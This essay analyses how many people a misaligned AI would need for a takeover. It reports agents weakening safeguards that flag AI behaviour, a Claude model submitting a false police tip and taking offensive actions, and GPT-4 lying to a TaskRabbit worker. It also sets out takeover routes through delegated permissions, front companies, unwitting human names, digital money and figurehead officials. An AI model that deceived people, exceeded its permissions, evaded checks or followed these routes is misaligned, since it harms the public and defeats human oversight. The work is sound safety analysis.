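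The Edward Snowden case shows how much one trusted person can do. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of classified files. The intelligence committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents. The NSA had roughly 1,000 system administrators at the time, and Snowden had worked as one. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule for some of their work and a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent, mostly through automation.

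In the invented example, going from 1,000 people who can act alone to 100 who need a partner lowers the chance of finding enough help from near certainty to about one in four. The NSA found this change hard to make, and the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

In a smaller case in Australia, the attacker no longer had permission to use the system. Vitek Boden had supervised work for the company that installed control equipment on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Queensland. After he left the company and the local council declined to hire him, he spent weeks in early 2000 sending commands to the pumping stations, and raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. Boden went to prison, and Queensland's Court of Appeal set out the facts in a 2002 judgment.

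Thousands of labourers without the right access could not have done what either man did. But neither man kept control of the system he entered. A takeover needs lasting access or damage that people can't undo, so the two cases are much better evidence about how few people it takes to get into a system than about how few it takes to keep control of it.

Alexander's plan is also an early example of how the trusted person's role could end. The NSA wanted fewer administrators because the scripts that would replace them, unlike people, could not betray an employer. That reasoning is sound for ordinary software but much less so for an AI agent, which could also betray the organization using it.

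### Handing the permission to an agent

An AI no longer needs the trusted person once the organisation has given it that person's permissions. The AI doesn't have to deceive or threaten anybody to get them, because managers have their own reasons to hand over access, mainly speed.

*When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote code themselves. Over the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. In the chatbot years, AI-written code could reach the company's software only if a person pasted it in, so that person supplied access as well as judgement. An agent that edits files needs permission to change them itself.

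OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone inside one company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often the agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

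| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase is not a clean measure of ability. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

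The 79 percent matters most here because monitoring is also a form of protection. A researcher who watches a training run for faults can also notice that the model is behaving strangely. If a misaligned AI did the monitoring instead, one fewer person could catch it. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever led them to do it, the agents were able to alter the company's own checks on AI.

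OpenAI says in its September report that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and authorise decisions to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. In November, the company's summary was that "humans are still central to AI development", which is quoted in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

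An AI developer is probably years ahead of a typical power company in this, but agents are spreading well beyond programmers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who supervises several agents presumably looks less closely at each one.

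These figures measure use, so they give only a rough idea of permissions. A user whose agent can tidy a spreadsheet counts the same as one whose agent can change the settings of a live power system. It would be more helpful to know how many accounts with special rights belong to agents, and how often a person has to approve an action before the agent takes it. Few companies publish either number. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and these two numbers would be worth adding to those indicators.

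### A hundred agents may count as one

Handing permissions to agents can also weaken rules that require two administrators to agree. If a hundred agents running on the same model replace a hundred administrators, they will probably share the same flaws, so requiring a second agent's approval would give little protection.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises this problem for human plotters. Today even dictators depend on officials, soldiers and workers, which spreads power through society. If a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person, that check on the leader's power would disappear. Forethought adds that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few systems, so a hidden loyalty in those few could spread to every institution that used their successors.

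Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both rules would also help against a misaligned AI. With several providers, an AI that needed two approvals would have to persuade a system trained by another company. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Companies use similar data and methods, so their models could share some flaws. A second approval from a person would be more independent than one from another company's model.

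### What Anthropic's agents did with the access they had

Agents do not always stay within their permissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude took during tests and in daily use by the company's staff. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

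On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police, and the model used it to submit an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not filling in forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

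That case involved no privileged access. Anyone could use the form, and its designers had assumed that whoever used it would be a person with something to report. Many public systems are designed on the same assumption. The instructions had a similar weakness, because they listed what the agent must not do and left it free to do everything else. A trusted employee fills such gaps with common sense, and an organisation that replaces the employee gives that up.

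The findings are weak evidence about takeover. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact. None of the four kinds of action involves recruiting a person, keeping access for later or gaining authority over an institution. Working around a paywall to finish a task is bad behaviour for an agent, but many harmless programs and people do it too.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, in which models carrying out exercises attacked real systems. Even in those incidents, it found that the models were only trying to solve the exercises, and that some tried to stop the task. They didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. These findings are somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic was assessing its own product. In the same assessment, its researchers edited one record to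 make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and the model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Such a system would be a poor choice for sensitive permissions even if it had no plan to seek power.

### Taking a permission back

Organisations can reverse a decision to delegate work to AI more easily than they can undo a robot factory or a new technology. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic, after its October findings, cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents.

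OpenAI had taken more drastic action in July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that provided computing environments for training, which it later restored with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

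On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Within a week the computing power going to models of that class fell by a further 59 percent, but researchers moved their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. So taking a permission away from one AI system may mostly move the work to another, without returning any of it to people.

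Withdrawing agents also gets harder as people come to rely on them. EconoTimes reports that, when asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Human alternatives to the agents can also disappear. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped because agents now do much of that work, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. That team could presumably restart them next week, but in five years its members may have left or forgotten how to run them.

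Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, other options for doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. OpenAI's July shutdown is good evidence that its staff still had effective decision rights. The answers about headcount suggest that the other options for doing the work are already getting weaker.

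Records of what agents do are another safeguard that depends on people. The false tip reached the police in July, but the public didn't learn of it until October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The tip was harmless, but an agent that controlled something important could do serious harm in three months.

### Decisions that governments have reserved for people

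Whether to use nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a decision that states say they will leave to humans. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and no one else has to agree. Carrying out the order takes more people, including at least two officers to launch a land-based missile, and they might refuse.

Several of the commitments are in writing:

- In its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the US government undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.
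- Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Congress put the principle into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a nuclear order.
- In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

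The law is the hardest of these to undo because changing it takes another act of Congress. However, it only states a policy and sets no penalty. A new administration can, on its own, replace a posture review. The understanding between Biden and Xi is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, is not a party to any of the four.

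Commitments on other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each strike, and the directive can allow weapons that select and attack targets by themselves if they pass a review by senior officials. A misaligned AI that controlled such weapons would need someone to have deployed them, but might not need anyone's agreement to fire.

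Keeping the final decision for a person also gives less protection if AI supplies the information behind it. A president who has minutes to respond to a warning of attack can't check the sensors. If an AI had produced a false warning, the president would be an unwitting helper with full authority to give the order. The American and joint commitments of 2022 cover this danger on paper, because they apply to the steps that inform a decision as well as the order itself. The affirmation by Biden and Xi covers only the decision.

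## Checking what law and finance still reserve for people

An AI can't rent a warehouse in its own name. A lease needs a tenant with legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies have it, but no major legal system gives it to AI systems, so an AI can do business only through a person or company.

| To do this | Someone must be | What an AI agent can already do for them |
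|---|---|---|
| Own property | The owner, a person or company | Choose and buy things with the owner's money |
| Make a contract | A party that a court can hold to it | Negotiate and accept terms |
| Hold a bank account | A customer whom the bank has identified | Make payments within limits the customer sets |
| Direct a corporation | A human being (in Delaware and Germany), or a board with at least one (in Britain) | Prepare the decisions that directors adopt |
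| Employ someone | An employer who owes wages and taxes | Advertise a job, choose a candidate and set tasks |

Software has been doing some of this for decades. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts, and that laws such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make the results binding without treating the software as a person. If the software makes a mistake, its user is responsible. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, when it made Air Canada pay for wrong advice about a refund that the chatbot on its website had given. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible.

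### One name, many transactions

A company with one director and one bank account can place 10,000 orders, rent servers in several countries and run a payroll for thousands of people. Making more transactions requires hardly any more people to lend their names, and the minimum is about one person.

It is hard to run a company with no people at all, because banks want to know whom they are dealing with. Under a US rule that took effect in 2018, a bank must identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a corporate customer. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, even if nobody owns that much of it. Britain has required company directors to verify their identity with the companies register since November 2025.

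A person who lends their name to an AI's business may do very little work, but investigators can find them, question them and hold them liable. The AI could spread its business over more names, but each would be another person who might talk. If 20 people each had an independent 10 percent chance of attracting an investigator's attention in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. With a single name the chance would be 10 percent, but freezing one account could stop all of the AI's business.

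### A company with nobody in it

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a way around this in 1986. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes his hypothetical company, which gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

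Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, made the argument more specific from 2014 onwards, using the example of the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's members can largely write their own rules, and it doesn't need a board of human directors. A founder could commit the company to follow a software system's decisions and then leave it with no members. The software would control the company's property and contracts without being a legal person itself, because the company is one.

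The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes as Bayern does. Many states also dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so Bayern's case depends on the founder's agreement being able to override such rules. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the arrangement could work. But according to the summary in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), LoPucki objected that such companies would help people evade responsibility, make illicit business easier and weaken democratic control.

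Brensing thinks later rules on disclosing who owns a company have partly met these concerns. But in March 2025, after Brensing wrote this, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, the US law that Brensing cites.

No court appears to have ruled on a company like Bayern's, and such a company might not survive a challenge. Even if it did, a misaligned AI would gain little by removing the last member. A company with one inattentive member can sign the same contracts, and it looks more normal to a bank. The main difference is that a company with no members would leave investigators with nobody to question.

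### What the statutes forbid

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted such a law, starting with Idaho in 2022.

Idaho's section, as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not change the standing of existing companies. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since May 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, the weather, plants or bodies of water. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged the Utah law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. In June 2026 The Regulatory Review described the case as pending.

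Tennessee joined them in April 2026. Its act excludes AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person" throughout the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick says the exclusion also covers terms such as "human being" and "natural person". A Kentucky state representative proposed a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

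The three enacted laws deny legal personhood to AI. They don't settle Bayern's question, because the legal person in Bayern's case is the company, which the AI only runs.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes much closer. Under the bill, an AI could not be an officer, director or manager of any company, and any attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. An AI could not own or control property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything it earned or managed would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Owners would have to supervise their systems, and courts could disregard a shell company that someone had set up to avoid liability for harm.

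Ohio has not passed the bill. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported in November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and probably wouldn't get any before the legislature's December deadline. Unpassed bills lapse when the two-year session ends, so the sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

Even the Ohio bill doesn't address a human director who signs whatever the AI recommends. Such a director might breach the duty of supervision, but somebody would have to notice the breach before the duty could be enforced. These laws are useful mainly for keeping a human or a company liable. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma said the aim was to stop companies from blaming accidents on the AI. These laws put hardly any limit on how much business an AI can do through one willing or careless person.

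### Whether some rights would make people safer

Brensing proposes having AIs run companies openly. An AI would operate through a company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that people control. The holding company would carry the final liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing says a pilot using European limited companies is in development. A misaligned AI could exploit this arrangement if the people in the holding company didn't understand what the subsidiary was doing well enough to stop it. If they only signed the accounts, they would provide no more oversight than the inattentive member.

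Chesterman thinks states could give AI systems legal personality but shouldn't do so now. A company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, whereas an AI's may be opaque even to those who built it. Making the AI liable could let its makers avoid responsibility, and an "electronic person" that owns nothing couldn't pay damages. Chesterman would rather make owners keep records, supervise their systems and hold enough money to pay for harm.

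Chesterman remarks that if one state recognised an AI as a person, other states would probably accept that status, much as they accept one another's companies. A single state's decision could therefore weaken the need for a human name in many countries. The closest any state has come is Saudi Arabia's grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt.

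*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the strongest case on the other side. It considers an AI whose goals differ from its owner's and which is property under current law. If the AI's goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the owner has strong reason to switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI has strong reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other first.

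This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose sensibly end up worse off than if both had held back. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists the payoff to people first and the payoff to the AI second.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **People attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI each score one point more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and score 1 each, though each would have scored 2 if neither had attacked.

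Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, so that people and AI can trade. People might supply computing power, for example, and get a cancer drug in return. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to switch it off. Promising never to switch it off wouldn't help much, because people could break the promise as AI became more capable.

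Suppose that trade over many years is worth 5 to each side, and that an attack ends it. Mutual peace is now worth 7 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 3, so each side does best to stay peaceful if the other does. But mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. Peace therefore requires both sides to believe that the other will keep trading.

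People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will have it for longer than most readers think, because even an AI that is better at everything may prefer to spend its time on its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. In Mohseni's bargaining model, however, the AI gains nothing from paying people well once it would keep enough of its output without them. If this model is correct, rights would keep the peace mostly while the AI still needs people anyway.

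These rights would also let an AI own a warehouse and employ its staff in its own name, without having to find a human director, whatever their effect on its motives. Salib and Goldstein say that rights are no panacea and could be the basis for legal duties on AI systems, but those duties would have to replace the safeguard of an AI needing a person to act for it.

### How agents pay

The financial industry is building payment systems for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme that gives an agent its own payment credential, linked to a cardholder who can set limits. Google followed in September with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed record shows what the user authorised the agent to buy. All three assume that the agent acts for an identified customer, so although they make it easier for an AI to spend money, they also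 help investigators find out whose money it was.

In practice, a digital currency wallet belongs to whoever holds its secret key, and software can hold a key. In May 2025, the exchange company Coinbase introduced a system that lets a program pay a website directly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that keep a fixed value in dollars.

Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that posted on social media, attracted money this way in 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after they exchanged public messages. The bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so a person held the money even though Andreessen was dealing with the AI.

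Identity rules apply again when someone wants to spend such money on ordinary purchases. Exchanges in most large markets have to identify their customers, and few landlords or power companies accept bitcoin. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze their tokens, and the GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires them to be able to do so under a lawful order. An AI could probably hold digital money without a person's name attached, but it would struggle to pay for running a factory with it.

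### Shops run by an AI

An AI that can make payments won't necessarily make money. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tested this in spring 2025 by having a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon's staff filled the fridge.

The shop started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800, according to Anthropic's account. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, handed out discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run its vending machines.

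Newer models did better. By December 2025 Anthropic had added shops in New York and London and given the shopkeeper better tools, and it rarely lost money over a week. The model still missed legal problems that a careful manager would have caught. It was ready to fix a price for onions months in advance until someone told it about a 1958 American law against onion futures, and it offered someone a security job for less than California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom that month, reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving its stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

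These trials show how an AI-run business currently divides the work. The AI makes the commercial decisions, people handle the goods, and a company owns the money. The trials don't show what a model of late 2026 could earn, because they were small, used models that are now old, and served mostly customers who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper.

### When software is the employer

An AI first hired someone in early 2023, in a well-known test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR) checked whether the model could acquire resources and act on its own. One task required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

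The researchers operated the account and carried out the steps for the model, though the story is often told as if the AI had done all this alone. The model did come up with the lie itself, and the lie was enough to get a paid stranger to help unwittingly.

On RentAHuman, which opened three years later, the employer can openly be software. A requester describes the task, the place and the proof required. The requester, or an AI agent acting for them, picks a worker, and a third party holds the money in escrow until the requester approves the evidence. JURIST lists tasks such as checking that a shop exists, holding up a sign for a photograph and watering a tree that looks dry. heise online's *Rent a human* found that requests ranged from plausible to nonsensical, and that people had written some of them.

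The company's founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, which is four cents a month per user. Two outside studies counted tasks rather than sign-ups.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task listings found | 303 | 779 |
| Possible sign of an AI requester | 99 came through software channels | 72 carried an "agent" or "bot" label |
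| What had become of them | 37 marked as completed | 404 cancelled |

The February figures come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). Of the 37 completed tasks, 35 had no worker on record, so requesters may simply have closed them. One of the researchers applied for a trivial online task, did it and sent in the proof, but never received an acceptance or any pay.

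The May figures come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) and include one listing from a rival site. The 72 listings with an agent or bot label came from only 20 displayed names. Three quarters of those listings asked for something in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the listings labelled as human. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty, and still were in August.

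Neither study can establish how many requesters were AI systems acting on their own. People can post through a software channel, so Mehta and Deshkumar's 99 is too high as a count of AIs. An agent can also use a web browser and look like a person. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all those posted through software, so workers had no reliable way to know who or what was hiring them. YeckehZaare found that 31 percent of listings in May asked workers to prove their own identity.

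All this is very weak evidence that AI systems already employ people in large numbers, but it is better evidence about the supply of workers. The 303 listings in February had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, for tasks that typically paid $25. An AI with money to spend would not have trouble finding people to run errands.

The law on such hiring is unsettled. An agent can't be a party to a contract, so a worker who isn't paid has to work out whether to sue the developer, the account holder or the platform. JURIST adds that the more precisely software specifies a task, the stronger the argument that the worker is an employee with rights such as a minimum wage. Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused intended or should have foreseen, but an agent with a broad goal may give an instruction that its owner never saw. If the work is split into many small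 errands, each worker may see only a harmless part.

The same article contains a small test of how far financial rules still reach. Its writer, a lawyer in Iran, tried to register as a worker, and the platform replied that tasks were not available there. The marketplace pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and Mehta and Deshkumar found only 13 of 303 tasks priced in digital currency. Cutting a marketplace like this off from the banks would probably shut most of it down.

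### What money does to the number of knowing helpers

An AI with money and a company's name would need far fewer human allies than Karnofsky assumes in his scenario. It could rent space from a landlord and hire electricians and couriers. These people would need payment and instructions, but they wouldn't have to support a takeover or know that one was planned.

Even the person whose name a misaligned AI uses may not know they are helping it. The owner of an honest business who gives an AI agent a budget and stops reading its reports has supplied a bank account, a credit history and the power to hire. So a misaligned AI probably needs no knowing helpers to get legal and financial standing, though it still needs at least one unwitting helper.

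Wages limit how many more people an AI could hire. At $40,000 a year, Forethought's figure for an American manual worker, a thousand people would cost $40 million, which a medium-sized company could pay without attracting much attention. Twenty million people would cost $800 billion. No front company could hide a payroll that large, but none would need to, because existing employers already pay nearly all the people who keep AI hardware running.

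Money buys some services much more easily than others. A stranger will photograph a storefront for $25, but a grid operator knows that opening a switch for a bribe risks prison. Licensed suppliers check who their customers are. Paid workers also notice things and talk to each other and to journalists, so if an AI hires hundreds of people, any of them could become curious. Workers also leave when they are no longer paid.

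### If someone exposes the AI

One objection is that everything an AI gets through law and finance depends on institutions that people run. Once those people realise that an AI controls the company, banks can freeze its accounts, courts can unwind its contracts and the police can question its director.

This is a good objection when the AI is still small. An AI with one company and a few rented servers could lose both in a day and have no legal recourse. Exposing the AI would therefore help defenders a great deal, so the records behind agent payments and the person named in a bank's files matter more than statutes about personhood.

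But freezing an account doesn't undo what the money has already bought, such as delivered goods and finished work. Contracts wouldn't automatically become void either. The company is the tenant, so a judge would need a reason such as fraud to set its lease aside, and suppliers who acted in good faith would want to be paid. Governments could use emergency powers to move faster, if they knew which companies to look for.

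Digital money is even harder to recover. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said less than 4 percent of the money had been frozen and more than a quarter could no longer be traced. The whole industry knew about the theft, and much of it was helping with the search. However, North Korea is a state with its own territory and long experience in laundering money, advantages that an AI acting through a front company would not have.

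Conventional money is easier to stop. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, most of it within days. But Russia kept paying its soldiers and suppliers, because its own banks processed the payments and people in the country accepted roubles. An exposed AI could keep making payments only where officials, banks and workers were still willing to deal with it.

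## Judging whether a takeover would need political cover

Russia could keep paying its soldiers after 2022 because it had a government that people were used to obeying. A misaligned AI would start without one, so it would need people with public authority to act for it or leave it alone, at least while they could still stop it.

Political cover combines three services, which need very different numbers of people. Suppose an AI wants a government to take control of a region's power stations:

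- A minister signs the order. This is the human face, a person whose office makes an instruction look lawful.
- Soldiers, police and civil servants carry it out. This is obedience.
- Newspapers, courts and voters let it pass, or argue about it for months. This is acquiescence, which delays a response.

One person can supply the human face. A minister's order is just as valid if they copied it from an AI's recommendation, and they may sincerely believe the decision was their own. An AI might want two or three such people in case one died, lost an election or grew suspicious, but it wouldn't need hundreds. Acquiescence involves millions of people, but they only have to do nothing, so nobody has to recruit them. The number of people needed for obedience is the hardest of the three to estimate, and the best evidence comes from research on coups.

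### What past seizures of power needed

In a military coup, officers use troops to seize the government, while in an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives Venezuela as the best example of the second kind in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

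Military coups have often needed few people. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions usually have 1,500 to 3,000 soldiers in total.

A small group can win a coup because most of the army waits to see who is winning. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else does. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two more familiar ideas, that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. In Singh's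 account, plotters win by convincing the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded, which is why so many have tried to seize the radio station.

A simple model shows how much expectations matter. Suppose an officer thinks a coup will succeed with probability q. Ending up on the losing side would cost the officer L, in prison or worse. Joining the coup also has a cost d, because the officer dislikes it. Then:

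- joining the coup costs (1 − q) × L + d on average;
- staying with the government costs q × L on average.

An officer does better by joining when q > ½ + d / 2L. If L is 10 and d is 2, an officer who opposes the coup will still join it if they think its chance of success is above 60 percent. But if d is as large as L, the officer won't join even if they are certain the coup will succeed. Many officers might feel that strongly about serving an AI against their own species. A human figurehead would help the AI with the army as well as the courts, because soldiers who thought they were following an ordinary general would have a much smaller d.

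A small force can come close to taking power. In April 1967, in one of seven coup attempts in Ghana that Singh examined closely, a lieutenant with about 120 soldiers took the radio station in Accra, announced a change of government and nearly succeeded. By contrast, the Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days, although its leaders included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. Boris Yeltsin had publicly defied them from the top of a tank, and state television showed the pictures that evening.

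The analyst Mitchell Sutton considers Singh's data uniformly high-quality, though the interviews come mainly from Ghana. Davidson adds that established democracies rarely have military coups, so the record is better evidence about fragile states than about the countries that lead in AI.

Holding a country also takes far more people than seizing its capital. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, plus roughly twice as many informants, for a population of 16.4 million. A 2006 US Army manual suggests at least 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents to defeat an insurgency, though it says the right number depends on the situation.

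| Task | Historical guide | People needed in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the government | Three battalions | 1,500–3,000 |
| Watch the population | East Germany's full-time secret police, 5.5 per 1,000 residents | about 275,000 |
| Hold down a population that resists | US Army guideline, 20 per 1,000 residents | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out tax collectors, judges and everyone else who runs a state from day to day. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, covers the supporters a ruler depends on, called the "winning coalition". It measures the coalition's size on a rough five-step scale, so it gives no headcount. Its theory does explain why a headcount can mislead. When a ruler needs a small coalition and can choose it from a large pool, each member is easy to replace and so tends to stay loyal. An AI that could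 replace an official with software would have even more of this advantage.

### When nobody can refuse

Some of the people a coup depends on may refuse to take part. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

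"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. Military robots that fully replaced soldiers and obeyed one person would not hesitate as the Korean troops did. Civil servants can also delay an order, leak it or resign, but AI systems in their jobs might do none of these. Even a general strike would lose much of its force if the ruler could replace the strikers.

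Davidson suggests that controlling one machine in ten could be enough for a plotter if the other nine did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The fraction is an illustration rather than an estimate, but the idea fits Singh's account, in which the forces that stand aside matter as much as those that act.

Some of this argument about human plotters applies equally well to an AI acting for itself, and some does not.

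| Step in the argument | For a human plotter | For a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Removes people who could refuse | The same |
| The machines obey the plotter | Someone has to build in that loyalty | The machines have to share the AI's goals or be under its control |
| Nobody notices in time | A leader can act openly and claim legal authority | The AI has to seem loyal, or act through someone with authority |
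| Rivals lack equally good AI | The plotter has to keep the best systems to themselves | Other AI systems could help people detect it |

The first step applies fully to a misaligned AI. Generals and ministers would automate for their own reasons, mainly competition with other countries, and the AI would benefit without having to arrange the automation itself.

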